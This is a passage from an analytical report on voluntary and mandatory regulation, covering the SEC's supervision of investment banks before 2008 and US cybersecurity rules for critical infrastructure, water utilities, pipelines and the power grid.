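| Less assets that are hard to sell | 3 | 3 |
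| Tentative net capital | 7 | 7 |
| Less deductions for market and credit risk | 4 | 2.5 |
| Net capital | 3 | 4.5 |
| Minimum (2% of $50 billion) | 1 | 1 |
| Excess over the minimum | 2 | 3.5 |

The firm has raised no new capital, but it can now move another $1.5 billion to other parts of the group. The SEC expected this kind of result and wrote that the deductions would fall "substantially". As safeguards, it required firms to hold at least $1 billion of tentative net capital and $500 million of net capital, and to notify it if tentative net capital fell below $5 billion.

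In return, the holding company agreed to

- calculate the whole group's capital every month by the Basel method, and warn the SEC if it fell, or was likely to fall, below 10% of risk-weighted assets;
- give the SEC the information on risk that its own senior risk managers received;
- run and document a risk-management system for the whole group;
- let the SEC examine the holding company and any affiliate without another main regulator; and
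- keep enough liquid assets to last a year without new unsecured loans.

Much of this was management-based regulation within a voluntary programme. About 13 monitors, in teams of three, followed the firms, and seven inspectors tested whether the controls worked. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described monthly meetings with each firm's risk managers and quarterly meetings with senior managers. The staff also compared the same line of business across firms, and these reviews led four firms to change their capital calculations. The staff didn't rate the firms' risk systems.

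A firm that left the program would have lost the model-based calculation and its way of satisfying European regulators. But SEC staff said that the option to leave created tension whenever the Commission wanted to impose stricter requirements.

### What the Inspector General found at Bear Stearns

Bear Stearns was the smallest of the five and held many mortgage securities. In June 2007 two hedge funds it managed collapsed because of losses on subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit. During the week of 10 March 2008, lenders stopped renewing even loans to the firm that were backed by good collateral. On 16 March JPMorgan Chase agreed to buy Bear Stearns, with financing from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

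Senator Charles Grassley asked the SEC's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, to examine how the agency had supervised Bear Stearns. According to the Inspector General's report, *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), the firm met the programme's capital and liquidity requirements throughout, including in its last week. It had about $33 of assets for every dollar of equity, so a fall of about 3% in their value would have wiped out its shareholders.

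Before Bear Stearns joined the program, SEC staff knew that its mortgage holdings had been growing for years and had exceeded the firm's own limits, but they made no effort to reduce them. They also knew that the firm's risk managers sometimes lacked expertise in mortgage securities and did not review its mortgage models on time. The Inspector General's outside expert, the economist Albert Kyle, found no sign that the staff had required or pressed the firm to raise more equity before March 2008.

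The supervision was thin. The Commission approved four of the five firms before its inspectors had finished examining them. In March 2007 the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, moved inspections of the holding companies to the division that ran the programme, which completed none in the following 18 months. The rule required outside auditors to review each firm's risk controls, but the staff, without explicit authority to make the change, let the firms' internal auditors do the work.

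The liquidity test was also flawed because it assumed that a firm cut off from unsecured loans for a year could still borrow against good collateral. Bear Stearns was more cautious, and from November 2006 it tried to arrange secured loans that lenders could not suddenly withdraw. Its liquid assets grew from $7.6 billion in May 2007 to $21 billion in early March 2008, above the required $5 billion, but it still ran out of funding within days.

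The division that ran the programme called the report fundamentally flawed. It complained that the auditors had not interviewed its senior managers and had relied on informal staff notes. It also argued that no international standard had prepared for a run on secured loans. It compared its own requirements to a ten-foot levee, two feet higher than the standard required, that was hit by a fifteen-foot storm surge. The Inspector General replied that auditors had spoken with the division's managers weekly, and sometimes daily, and noted that the division had accepted 20 of the 23 recommendations addressed to it.

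The division had a fair point about the run, since commercial banks' models did not account for that danger either. But this does not explain the unfinished inspections or the early approvals, which the division acknowledged it knew about. The Inspector General did not claim that better supervision would have saved Bear Stearns, and the audit was not meant to determine why the firm failed.

### The end of the programme

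The other four firms lasted until September 2008. On 15 September Lehman Brothers announced that it would file for bankruptcy, and Bank of America announced that it would buy Merrill Lynch. Six days later the Federal Reserve agreed to let Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley convert into bank holding companies, which would bring both under its supervision.

Cox closed the programme on 26 September, according to the press release in Hedge Fund Law Blog's *SEC ends CSE program for investment banks*. He said that day, in the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), that recent months had made it "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work." He argued that firms' freedom to withdraw at any time weakened the programme's mandate. In a memorandum to the Inspector General, he added that the SEC had no explicit legal authority to make the holding companies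 report their capital, keep liquid assets or limit their leverage. He had asked Congress for these powers in July.

The SEC also had no firms left to supervise at group level, which was a simpler reason to close the program. Cox's explanation shifts some of the blame from his agency to Congress. His staff told the Inspector General that they had always believed they could order a firm to raise capital or shrink its balance sheet. If they were right, the SEC had powers it failed to use. Compulsory supervision did not guarantee a better result either. The mortgage lender IndyMac, which failed in July 2008, had a supervisor with full legal powers, and the Treasury's Inspector General found that the supervisor had acted too late.

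The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 abolished the legal basis for this kind of SEC supervision. The SEC's *Rescission of Supervised Investment Bank Holding Company Rules* explains that a securities firm that needs a group supervisor to satisfy a foreign regulator may register with the Federal Reserve instead. Registration is still voluntary, but the Federal Reserve has long experience of supervising whole groups.

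### Did the 2004 rule let leverage jump?

Many accounts of the financial crisis claim that the SEC had limited investment banks to debts of about 12 times their capital, and that the programme removed this limit in 2004, allowing leverage to rise above 30. Andrew Lo's *Reading About the Financial Crisis* (2012) traced the story to an August 2008 article by Lee Pickard, who had run the SEC division responsible for the rule in the 1970s. The New York Times published a similar account that October, and prominent economists and legal scholars repeated it.

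The claim confuses two rules and two kinds of company. The old rule set a limit of 15 to 1, with a warning level at 12 to 1, but that limit covered only certain unsecured debts of the broker-dealer. Since 1975 firms could choose the 2% test instead, and the large ones had done so. The 33 to 1 figure is for the holding company, which had no such limit before 2004. Erik Sirri, who ran the same SEC division from 2006 to 2009, said in an April 2009 speech that the Commission "did not undo any leverage restrictions in 2004."

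The GAO reached the same conclusion about the rules in July 2009 and published the ratio of assets to equity for four of the firms.

| Assets per dollar of equity, year-end | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 34.5 | 18.7 | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Lehman Brothers | 28.4 | 23.7 | 26.2 | 30.7 |
| Merrill Lynch | 30.9 | 17.2 | 21.6 | 31.9 |
| Morgan Stanley | 22.5 | 24.2 | 31.7 | 33.4 |

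Three of the four firms had higher leverage in 1998, under the old rule, than in 2006, which refutes the claim that the old rule capped leverage at 12. But leverage rose at all four firms after 2003, so the trend depends on the starting year. Merrill Lynch's leverage jumped in 2007, three years after the rule changed. Losses may explain part of the jump, because they reduce equity and so raise the ratio even without new borrowing.

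A narrower version of the charge has not been ruled out. James Kwak, who described cultural capture, replied to Lo in The Baseline Scenario's *What Did the SEC Really Do in 2004?* (2012), pointing out that the new calculation left the broker-dealer with excess capital, which the holding company could use to expand elsewhere, as in the invented example above. Kwak did not know how much this had added to leverage and thought it was "perhaps not that much." SEC staff told the GAO that the broker-dealers generally had not used their lower haircuts to take larger positions, and officials at one of the firms attributed its higher leverage to market conditions and business opportunities. The staff and the firm both had an interest in giving these answers, and the published ratios are not enough to determine whether they were right.

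The stronger criticism is that the SEC never set a leverage limit for the groups. It modelled the programme on the Federal Reserve's supervision of bank holding companies. To count as well capitalised, those companies needed capital of at least 4% of total assets, which limited leverage to about 25 to 1. The SEC left this test out, partly because a simple ratio treats safe and risky assets alike and encourages firms to move assets off their balance sheets. The Federal Reserve's ratio and the investment banks' leverage ratios measure capital and assets differently, but on a rough comparison Morgan Stanley and Lehman Brothers would have failed the banks' test at the end of 2006.

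In Senate testimony, the law professor John Coffee (2009) said that the SEC had effectively abandoned its net capital rule and deferred to self-regulation. The first claim goes too far, since the 2% test and the new dollar minimums applied throughout. The second fits the Inspector General's findings much better. There is far stronger evidence that the SEC supervised these firms weakly than that it loosened a leverage limit.

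### Was it capture?

The industry's role is well documented. The blog This Modern World quotes testimony by Henry Paulson, then head of Goldman Sachs and later Treasury secretary, that global firms had "for many years, urged the SEC to reform its net capital rule". The SEC's *Comments on Proposed Rule* lists Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers among the commenters. Most of the 20 letters the SEC counted came from financial firms and their associations, and only two came from private individuals. After reading the letters, the SEC changed the calculation in ways that could reduce the deductions further, though it added the $5 billion warning level to compensate.

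The harmful shift that Carpenter and Moss require is harder to show. The broker-dealers got easier capital rules, but their parent companies accepted supervision where no American rule had applied before, so the programme did not displace a stronger one. It may have spared the firms stricter treatment in Europe, but nobody knows what European regulators would have demanded. The evidence also does not show that the firms caused the staff shortages or the unfinished inspections. It is therefore reasonable to suspect weakening capture in the capital calculation, but the poor supervision may have had nothing to do with capture.

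## The NIST Cybersecurity Framework and the bill it replaced

In 2012 the US Senate considered a bill that would have required owners of critical infrastructure, such as power plants, banks and water systems, to meet security standards. The bill failed, and in 2014 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary Cybersecurity Framework instead. The investment banks that joined the SEC's programme had to accept monitoring, but no agency checks how well a company that claims to use the NIST framework applies it.

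### The bill and the Chamber of Commerce

Senators Joe Lieberman, an independent, and Susan Collins, a Republican, introduced the first version with several Democrats in February 2012. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's summary, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have identified the systems whose disruption could cause mass deaths, evacuations or major economic damage. DHS would then have worked with the owners of those systems on security requirements, starting from existing industry practice.

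These rules would have been outcome-based. WilmerHale's *Senate Omnibus Cybersecurity Bill Emphasizes Critical Infrastructure Protection, Information-Sharing* explained that DHS could not have told owners how to run particular hardware or software, or which products to buy. Owners would have certified their compliance each year or hired an outside assessor. They would have faced civil penalties for violations, but the National Law Review noted that those who complied would have been protected from punitive damages.

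The bill already let firms choose their methods, so the dispute was mostly about whether the rules should be mandatory. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, led the opposition. Its chief lobbyist, Bruce Josten, wrote that the bill could weaken security by shifting companies' resources towards "meeting government mandates", according to Dark Reading's *While federal officials plea for legislation, Chamber of Commerce puts weight behind defeat of cybersecurity bill*.

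In July the sponsors made the standards voluntary. Lieberman later told the Senate, in the Congressional Record's *Cybersecurity Act of 2012* (2012), that they could not get the 60 votes needed to end debate while the standards were mandatory. Under the revised bill, the U.S. Senate's *Cybersecurity Act of 2012* (2012), a council of federal agencies would have coordinated "voluntary outcome-based cybersecurity practices" recommended by the private sector. Owners who adopted them would have received partial protection from lawsuits. The only firm duty the bill kept was to report significant cyber incidents that affected the most critical systems.

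The Chamber still objected. The Center for Regulatory Effectiveness's *Why Business Still Hates Lieberman's Cybersecurity Act* listed the Chamber's complaints, including the mandatory measures that remained, outside auditors, weak protection for confidential business information and the continued role of DHS. The sponsors replied that they were "baffled". According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Rockefeller, Cosponsors Correct Chamber of Commerce Confusion on Cybersecurity*, the Chamber had itself recommended incentives for voluntary security measures in a 2011 white paper.

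The Chamber had a point, however, because a company could reasonably have expected a voluntary standard to become binding later. Next TV's *Senate Votes to Consider Cybersecurity Act of 2012* reported that the revised bill let agencies that already regulated critical infrastructure make the voluntary standards enforceable.

The Senate voted 52–46 to end debate in August and 51–47 in November, short of the 60 votes needed both times. Some opponents had reasons of their own. Senator Charles Grassley pointed out that DHS had spent nearly $500 million over five years on a security programme for chemical plants and had only just begun to approve the plans of more than 4,000 facilities. Republicans also complained that the majority leader had blocked amendments.

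This case is better evidence of industry influence than most, because the bill's main sponsor said publicly that he had weakened it in response to business opposition. The evidence for capture is weaker. The Chamber did not win over an existing regulator, and nobody can tell how many of the 46 or 47 senators would have voted the other way without its campaign.

### How the framework works

President Obama had promised to act if Congress did not, and on 12 February 2013 he signed an executive order on the security of critical infrastructure. The order could not create new regulatory powers or offer protection from lawsuits. It directed NIST, a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards but does not regulate companies, to produce a framework with industry. NIST took written comments, held five open workshops around the country and published the first version exactly one year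 after the order.

Companies contributed heavily to the framework, but NIST controlled the drafting, and much of the text organises existing standards. Companies were also free to ignore it. Business groups much preferred this arrangement to the earlier Senate bill. Josten (2013) praised the "very sensible and nonregulatory provisions" of a new Senate bill, which became law in 2014 and gave NIST's work on voluntary standards a basis in statute.

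The framework sorts security work into functions, which it divides into categories and then into specific outcomes, such as keeping an inventory of equipment. For each outcome, it cites existing standards that explain how to achieve it. The first version had five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover.

An organisation describes its present security in a current profile and the security it wants in a target profile. A water utility might serve 3,000 people and have two operators who can control a pump from their phones. Part of its profiles might look like this.

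| Function | Current profile | Target profile |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | No list of equipment | A list of every computer and pump controller |
| Protect | Factory password on a controller that anyone can reach online | New password and a secure connection for remote access |
| Detect | Nobody looks for intrusions | An alert when someone changes a pump setting |
| Respond | No plan | One page of instructions and telephone numbers |
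| Recover | No backup | Saved controller settings and practice in running the pump by hand |

The utility turns the differences between the two columns into a to-do list, ranked by risk and cost. It would change the password first, since that costs nothing and closes the most dangerous gap, and might leave the alerts until next year's budget.

The framework's four tiers describe how an organisation manages cyber risk. At tier 1, "partial", the operators deal with problems as they arise. At tier 2, "risk informed", managers have approved some practices but have no policy for the whole utility. At tier 3, "repeatable", the utility has a written policy, follows it and updates it. At tier 4, "adaptive", it continually changes its practices in response to incidents and new threats. NIST does not expect everyone to reach tier 4 and advises organisations to move up when the reduction in risk justifies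 the cost.

The framework sets no minimum. The utility could copy its current profile into its target profile, do nothing and still say truthfully that it uses the framework. The framework works much like a management-based rule, but without the legal duty or inspections.

NIST has revised the framework twice. Version 1.1, in April 2018, added material on supplier risks and self-assessment. Version 2.0, in February 2024, added a sixth function, "govern", which covers who is responsible for cyber risk and how much of it the organisation will accept. In the example, the town council would have to settle those questions with the operators. Version 2.0 also addresses organisations of every kind, while earlier versions were aimed mainly at the owners of critical infrastructure.

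Defenders of flexible rules can fairly say that the framework has kept up with technology for a decade, while Congress might never have updated a 2012 law. But the original bill would have kept technical details out of the statute. DHS would have written the requirements, which would have specified results rather than products. The greater danger was that DHS would be slow to write or revise them, a serious objection given its record on chemical plants.

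### Use and effect

The framework is popular. Since 2017 a presidential order has required federal agencies to use it, and Italy, Israel and Uruguay drew on it for their national frameworks. It also gives engineers, managers, insurers and suppliers a common vocabulary, which has some value even for an organisation that never writes a profile.

Nobody knows how many companies use the framework, let alone whether it has made them safer. GAO, Congress's audit agency, tried repeatedly to find out. In GAO's 2018 report *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, officials at the federal agencies that lead the protection of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors said that the framework's voluntary nature made it hard to collect data. Surveys by a trade association and universities did not produce a usage figure for any whole sector either.

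A second report, GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020), found that most of the nine lead agencies still had no method of measuring use of the framework. HSToday reported that all 12 organisations GAO examined used it and described benefits, such as identifying risks and applying common standards. Their experience can show that the framework is useful to some users, but it is weak evidence about the thousands of others.

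GAO found that by 2022 agencies had determined the extent of the framework's use in three of the 16 sectors, had taken initial steps in four and had done nothing in nine. They had identified improvements in only two sectors. One was water, where the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the lead agency, found a 32% increase in the use of recommended security controls at 146 utilities. This is the most encouraging figure GAO reported, but it covers only about 0.3% of the country's nearly 49,500 community water systems. It also measures the use of controls, some of which the utilities may have added for reasons unrelated to the framework.

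The data are missing partly because the framework is voluntary. Researchers could test the banks' models and Responsible Care because banks had to report their risk estimates and chemical plants had to report their toxic releases. Most companies have no comparable duty to report their use of the framework or the attacks they suffer. The available evidence therefore does little to show whether the framework has prevented many attacks or few.

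The federal government changed its official view in March 2023. President Biden's National Cybersecurity Strategy credited voluntary approaches with real improvements but concluded that the lack of mandatory requirements had led to inadequate and inconsistent results. It called for minimum requirements in critical sectors, but kept the flexible approach by asking regulators to focus on performance and build on existing frameworks, including NIST's. By then, pipelines were already subject to binding federal rules, and the power grid had been for years.

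### The fight over water inspections

Under a 2018 law, water systems that serve more than 3,300 people must assess their risks, including those to their computers, write an emergency plan, and certify to EPA that they have done both. This is a management-based rule with light supervision, and compliance has been poor. The Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026) cites a 2024 EPA notice reporting that more than 70% of the systems inspected since September 2023 had violated basic requirements of the law.

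In March 2023 EPA tried another approach. It issued a memorandum telling states to check the cybersecurity of pumps, valves and other control equipment during the inspections of water systems they already carry out every three years. Several Republican-led states sued, and water industry groups joined them, arguing that EPA had skipped the required rulemaking procedure and exceeded its legal powers. A federal appeals court suspended the memorandum in July, and EPA withdrew it in October.

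The opponents blocked a binding rule, but this does not look much like regulatory capture, because EPA had tried to regulate them. Their legal argument was also reasonable. EPA later reviewed its powers on GAO's recommendation and found significant limits on its authority over wastewater systems and small drinking water systems, Hinchman (2026) told a House subcommittee in *Critical Infrastructure Protection*. The main obstacle was that Congress had never clearly given EPA that authority.

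In late July 2026, hackers began attacking the control systems of American water utilities. Willson (2026), in *'Frightening' cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations*, counted attacks on at least 30 systems in 12 states. In Braham, Minnesota, a city of fewer than 2,000 people, hackers shut down the controls of the treatment plant and well, and officials asked residents to save water for several hours. By 10 August, no major drinking water safety problem had come to light. Some experts linked the attackers to Iran.

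Michael Garcia, a former official at the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), told Willson that the utilities lacked basic controls that experts had known about for decades. This weakens the argument that binding standards from 2012 would be out of date by now, at least for the simplest measures, such as changing factory passwords.

It is less clear that the 2023 inspections would have prevented the attacks. Braham is too small for the 2018 law to cover, but state inspectors would probably have visited most small systems at least once before July 2026 and could have found an exposed controller. A town with a tiny budget might not have fixed a more expensive problem, though, and some critics doubted that water inspectors knew enough about cybersecurity to judge what they saw.

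The attacks have revived the dispute. On 10 August 2026 two Democratic senators, Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar, introduced the Water Cyber Shield Act, which would let EPA order utilities to fix weaknesses and would require evaluations of large utilities. It would also set standards that vary by tier and provide $600 million a year, according to *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026). Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican who chairs the Senate's environment committee, argued that utilities needed more resources. The Association of Metropolitan Water Agencies, which represents large public utilities, wanted help without "burdensome new" regulation, according to Water Online (2026).

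Several water associations support binding standards written by an independent organisation under EPA's oversight, a form of co-regulation modelled on the electricity industry. The sector's work on cybersecurity remains mostly voluntary, and Hinchman told Congress in May 2026 that its effect on security was still unknown.

### The incident-reporting rule

Congress did pass a binding law on reporting, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), after a major attack on the software company SolarWinds and another that shut down the Colonial Pipeline. The law requires critical infrastructure companies to report substantial incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, but these duties start only when CISA's detailed rule takes effect.

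CISA published a proposal in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 legal deadline for the final rule. A shutdown of its parent department, DHS, delayed the rule further, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November. Many commenters on the proposal wanted it to cover fewer companies, impose less work and fit better with other federal reporting rules.

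Industry's complaint about overlap has substance. *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a post by the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber, describes a GAO panel that heard how one incident at a utility can require reports to several agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions. The people filing those reports may also be the ones trying to restore service. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into making the CIRCIA rule fit existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

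But overlap is a reason to let companies send one report to every agency, not to leave the government without reports. The complaint also applies mainly to companies with several regulators. Small water utilities often have no security staff, so a mandate wouldn't take time away from existing security work.

The delay alone does not show that industry captured the rule. The text under review is secret, and Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, said it was unclear how far CISA had changed the proposal. The firm suggested that companies request meetings with White House officials before the review ended. Once the government publishes the rule, anyone can compare it with the 2024 proposal to see which requests CISA granted. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA,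 more than 14 years after the Senate's revised bill proposed a similar duty for owners of critical systems.

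## Cybersecurity rules for pipelines and for the power grid

Federal cybersecurity guidelines for American pipeline companies were voluntary until 2021. Electric utilities have had binding standards since the late 2000s, and the industry drafts them under a form of co-regulation. The two industries are otherwise alike in many ways. Both move energy over long distances and control remote equipment that may be decades old, and a failure in either can affect millions of people.

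### Voluntary guidelines for pipelines

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), best known for screening airline passengers, is also responsible for pipeline security. A 2007 law told it to issue binding pipeline rules if it judged them appropriate. TSA relied instead on voluntary guidelines and on inspections that companies could decline. The industry argued that regulation was unnecessary because operators already protected their systems well.

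In December 2018 GAO published a critical review of this arrangement. TSA's pipeline security branch had 14 staff in 2012 and 2013, one in 2014 and six from 2015 to 2018, for a network of more than 2.7 million miles. In 2014 it did not review any company's security policies. It ranked pipelines by risk to decide which to review first, but it had not updated the ranking method since 2014, and no outside expert had ever checked the method. For five years it had not tracked whether companies acted on its recommendations. Six of the ten operators GAO interviewed said TSA's level of cybersecurity expertise might limit its reviews.

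The guidelines also let operators decide which of their own facilities were critical, and TSA inspected only the facilities they listed. Operators of at least 34 of the 100 highest-risk pipeline systems listed none. Three of the ten operators told GAO that some companies might be taking advantage of the vague criteria. TSA officials replied that operators were best placed to judge, and that these companies had enough spare capacity to keep running if they lost any one facility. DHS, TSA's parent department, accepted all ten of GAO's recommendations but called the phrase "significant weaknesses" an unfortunate mischaracterisation, according to E&E News' *TSA’s oversight isn’t ensuring pipeline security, GAO reports*.

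### The Colonial Pipeline attack

Colonial Pipeline runs 5,500 miles of pipeline between Texas and the New York area and carried about 45% of the fuel used on the East Coast. Before the attack, TSA had asked the company to take part in a voluntary review of its network design. Colonial put it off. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, told Congress in June 2021 that the company had not refused the review, and he attributed the delay to the pandemic and a move to a new headquarters.

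In late April 2021 hackers used a password to log in to Colonial's network through an old remote-access account that did not require a second proof of identity. On 7 May they encrypted business computers, including those used for billing. Colonial found no sign that they had reached the equipment that runs the pipeline, but it shut the pipeline down as a precaution and did not restart it until 12 May. Panic buying emptied many filling stations. The company paid a ransom of 75 bitcoin, worth about $4.4 million. The Justice Department later recovered 64 of them, worth $2.3 million by then because the price had fallen.

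Nobody knows whether the postponed review would have found the old account. But the remedy was neither new nor expensive, and the same was true of the basic controls that the hacked water utilities lacked.

### The directives of 2021

TSA can issue emergency security directives without first consulting the public. Its first, on 27 May 2021, required about 100 critical pipeline operators to appoint a cybersecurity coordinator, report incidents and assess their own weaknesses. The industry accepted it with little complaint.

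TSA issued the second directive on 19 July, 73 days after the shutdown began. It withheld the text from the public as sensitive security information, according to Nextgov's *TSA’s New Cybersecurity Rules for Pipelines to Be Kept on Need-to-Know Basis* (2021). Dragos' *U.S. Transportation Security Administration Pipeline Security Directives* (2022), a paper by a security company that works for pipeline operators, explained that operators could not freely share the directive with their own contractors and suppliers either. The directive gave operators 120 days to reset the passwords on all their control equipment.

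Changing a password on an office computer takes a minute. But some of the small computers that open valves and run pumps cannot accept a new password, and others may fail during the change. Operators therefore prefer to alter them during planned shutdowns, which a gas company will not schedule in midwinter when its customers need heat. Dragos argued that many of the directive's requirements were designed for office systems and did not allow for these limits.

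In August 2021 seven trade associations, AFPM, AGA, AOPL, API, APGA, INGAA and GPA Midstream (2021), which together represent most of the pipeline industry, sent TSA a list of complaints. They wrote that

- the requirements were too prescriptive and the deadlines "untenable", so operators might have to choose between obeying the directive and running safely;
- parts of it could conflict with TSA's own guidelines and with other federal safety rules;
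- companies could propose alternative measures, but TSA had not explained how or how quickly it would judge them, or what a company could do if it refused;
- TSA had not answered technical questions, and some operators were guessing whether the rules covered their finance and personnel networks; and
- TSA had skipped the normal process of public notice and comment, and had not shared the threat information that it gave as the reason for urgency.

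These groups had an interest in easier rules, and Dragos sells services to the same companies. But the complaints were specific, and the associations did not ask TSA to withdraw the directive. The industry had earlier called regulation unnecessary, and it was now arguing about how to regulate.

### The outcome-based rewrite of 2022

TSA loosened the directive slightly in December 2021 and rewrote it in July 2022. TSA (2022) announced that the new version relied on performance-based measures and had "extensive input from industry stakeholders". The table compares three requirements in the December 2021 and July 2022 versions, using Dragos's side-by-side texts.

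| Subject | December 2021 | July 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords on control equipment | Reset all of them. If a device does not allow this, get TSA's approval for a plan to replace it. | Set a schedule for resets. For any device left out, describe other protection and when it will be in place. |
| Fixes for critical flaws that hackers are known to use | Install them on office systems within 15 days, or within 30 days with a written justification. | Put them first, on a timetable based on the company's own assessment of risk. |
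| Review of the network's design | Hire an independent reviewer every year. | Review it at least every two years. The reviewer need not be independent. |

Each operator had to write an implementation plan showing how and when it would achieve the required outcomes, such as keeping the pipeline running safely if hackers take over the office network. Data Protection Report's *TSA transitions to results based approach in revised pipeline cybersecurity directive* (2022) explains that operators had to submit the plan by 25 October 2022 and that, once TSA approved it, inspectors would check the company against it. Until TSA approved the plan, the company had to keep following many of the old requirements, so it gained nothing by submitting a weak plan and waiting.

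Suppose an operator has 40 old pump controllers that cannot accept new passwords. Under the 2021 text, it needed an approved plan to replace all 40. Under the 2022 text, it could propose to lock the controllers in cabinets, cut off remote access and replace them over several years. If TSA accepted the proposal, an inspector who found a cabinet unlocked could cite the operator. Nobody can issue such a citation under the NIST framework, because it is voluntary.

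The directive is mostly a management-based rule with required outcomes, so its effectiveness depends on whether TSA can recognise a bad plan. TSA (2026), in a document supporting its request to keep collecting the plans, reported that every operator had an approved plan and that the first plans often needed several revisions. This suggests that TSA did not approve them without scrutiny, although the agency attributed the revisions to confusion over what it wanted. Outsiders cannot check how well TSA reviewed the plans because the plans are secret.

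The rewrite eased some requirements but added testing of a company's wider defences, for example by staging mock attacks. The July 2023 renewal also required companies to test their plans. According to Dragos, they had to assess at least 30% of their measures each year and all of them within three years. The work is considerable but manageable for a large company. Operators told TSA that keeping the documents and records up to date takes about 800 hours a year, or roughly 40% of one full-time job. The directive leaves out more than 2,000 smaller operators, but the 100 largest carry 85% of the oil and gas that American pipelines transport.

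The industry asked for looser rules, and TSA openly credited its input to the rewrite, but there is little evidence of harm that would make this a case of capture weakening regulation. Operators gained control over their timetables and no longer had to hire independent reviewers, but TSA kept the power to reject plans and later added duties. The long period without binding rules before 2021 looks more suspicious, because the industry opposed regulation and benefited from its absence. However, GAO reported that TSA officials attributed the drop in reviews to federal budget cuts and a reorganisation, and it did not find that companies had caused the staff shortage.

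### The unfinished permanent rule

TSA must keep renewing the directives because each one expires. In November 2024 it proposed a permanent rule that would also cover railways and, to a lesser extent, bus companies. Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026) counted 115 pipeline systems among the 293 operators the rule would cover, and reported TSA's estimate that it would cost a total of $2.14 billion over ten years. Pipeline operators would compare their security each year with a target profile based on the NIST framework, and TSA would have to approve their plans. Any outside assessor would have to be independent.

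The public comment period closed in February 2025, but TSA had not issued the final rule by late June 2026. The Congressional Research Service thought that President Trump's order to reduce regulatory burdens might delay the rule and narrow its scope. The trade associations had a good argument that public comment would have caught the technical mistakes of 2021. But TSA wrote the emergency directive in weeks and corrected it within a year. The normal process began with a preliminary notice in 2022 and had not produced a rule more than three years later.

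### How the grid's standards are made

Electric utilities set up the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in 1968 to agree on voluntary standards for keeping the grid stable. In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and in 2005 Congress made reliability standards mandatory. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate electricity trade, chose NERC to write them. NERC's trustees are independent of the industry, but utility employees do most of the drafting and cast most of the votes.

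A new standard usually starts with a request from FERC, NERC's staff or a utility. A drafting team writes the text, NERC publishes it for comment, and a pool of registered voters then votes on it. At least three-quarters of the pool must take part. NERC divides the voters into groups, such as transmission owners, power producers and large customers. It calculates the share of "yes" votes in each group, and the average of those shares must be at least two-thirds.

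The averaging stops the largest group from deciding the result on its own. Suppose there were only three groups, and 55 of 100 transmission owners, 30 of 40 power producers and 9 of 10 large customers voted yes. That is 63% of all voters, but the average of 55%, 75% and 90% is 73%, so the standard would pass. If a standard fails, the drafting team revises it and holds another vote.

NERC's trustees then adopt the standard and send it to FERC, which can approve it or return it. FERC cannot rewrite the text and must by law give due weight to NERC's technical expertise, but it can order NERC to address a particular problem. When FERC approved the first eight cybersecurity standards in January 2008, it told NERC to remove a loophole in the industry's draft that let utilities apply "reasonable business judgment" in deciding how to comply.

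Regional organisations that work under NERC audit the utilities and propose penalties, which FERC may review. The law allows penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation, adjusted for inflation. In January 2019 NERC announced a $10 million settlement with a utility that had committed 127 violations, 13 of which it classed as serious. NERC withheld the company's name, but press reports identified it as Duke Energy, one of the largest American utilities. If the reports were right, the penalty equalled less than four hours of the company's 2018 revenue. A utility that weighed only such a fine against the cost of compliance would have little reason to comply, though audits and the risk of bad publicity add some pressure.

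### Low-impact equipment

The first grid standards had the same weakness as TSA's pipeline guidelines. Utilities decided which of their assets were critical, and most of the rules covered only the computers those assets depended on. In April 2009 NERC's chief security officer, Michael Assante, wrote to the industry that only 29% of the companies that owned or ran power plants had identified even one critical asset. So although the grid standards were binding, they left almost as much room for avoidance as voluntary ones.

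NERC eventually replaced the companies' judgement with fixed thresholds, which took effect in July 2016. The standards now sort the computer systems of the high-voltage grid into high, medium and low impact. For example, systems at the largest control centres are high impact, and those that could disable 1,500 megawatts or more at a single power plant are medium. The rest are low impact and exempt from most of the detailed requirements. Their owners need only a short list of basic measures, including staff awareness, locks, limits on electronic access and a plan for responding to incidents. Local distribution lines, which bring power to homes, are mostly outside the federal standards.

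The exemption makes some sense because the grid can usually cope with the loss of one small plant, and strict rules would cost its owner a lot for little public benefit. But hackers can attack many small plants at once if the plants use the same equipment. In March 2019 an attacker repeatedly restarted the firewalls of a company that ran wind and solar farms in the western United States, using a known flaw that the manufacturer had already fixed. Operators lost contact with the sites for a few minutes at a time. No customer lost power, and all the equipment involved was low impact. A new standard for low-impact systems, which took effect in April 2026, requires owners to control suppliers' remote access to them.

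The threshold also gives owners a reason to keep equipment just below it. A company that splits the controls of a 2,000-megawatt plant into two separate systems, neither of which can affect more than 1,000 megawatts, may reduce its obligations. The split can also improve security, because an intruder who gets into one system can no longer stop the whole plant.

### How long revisions take

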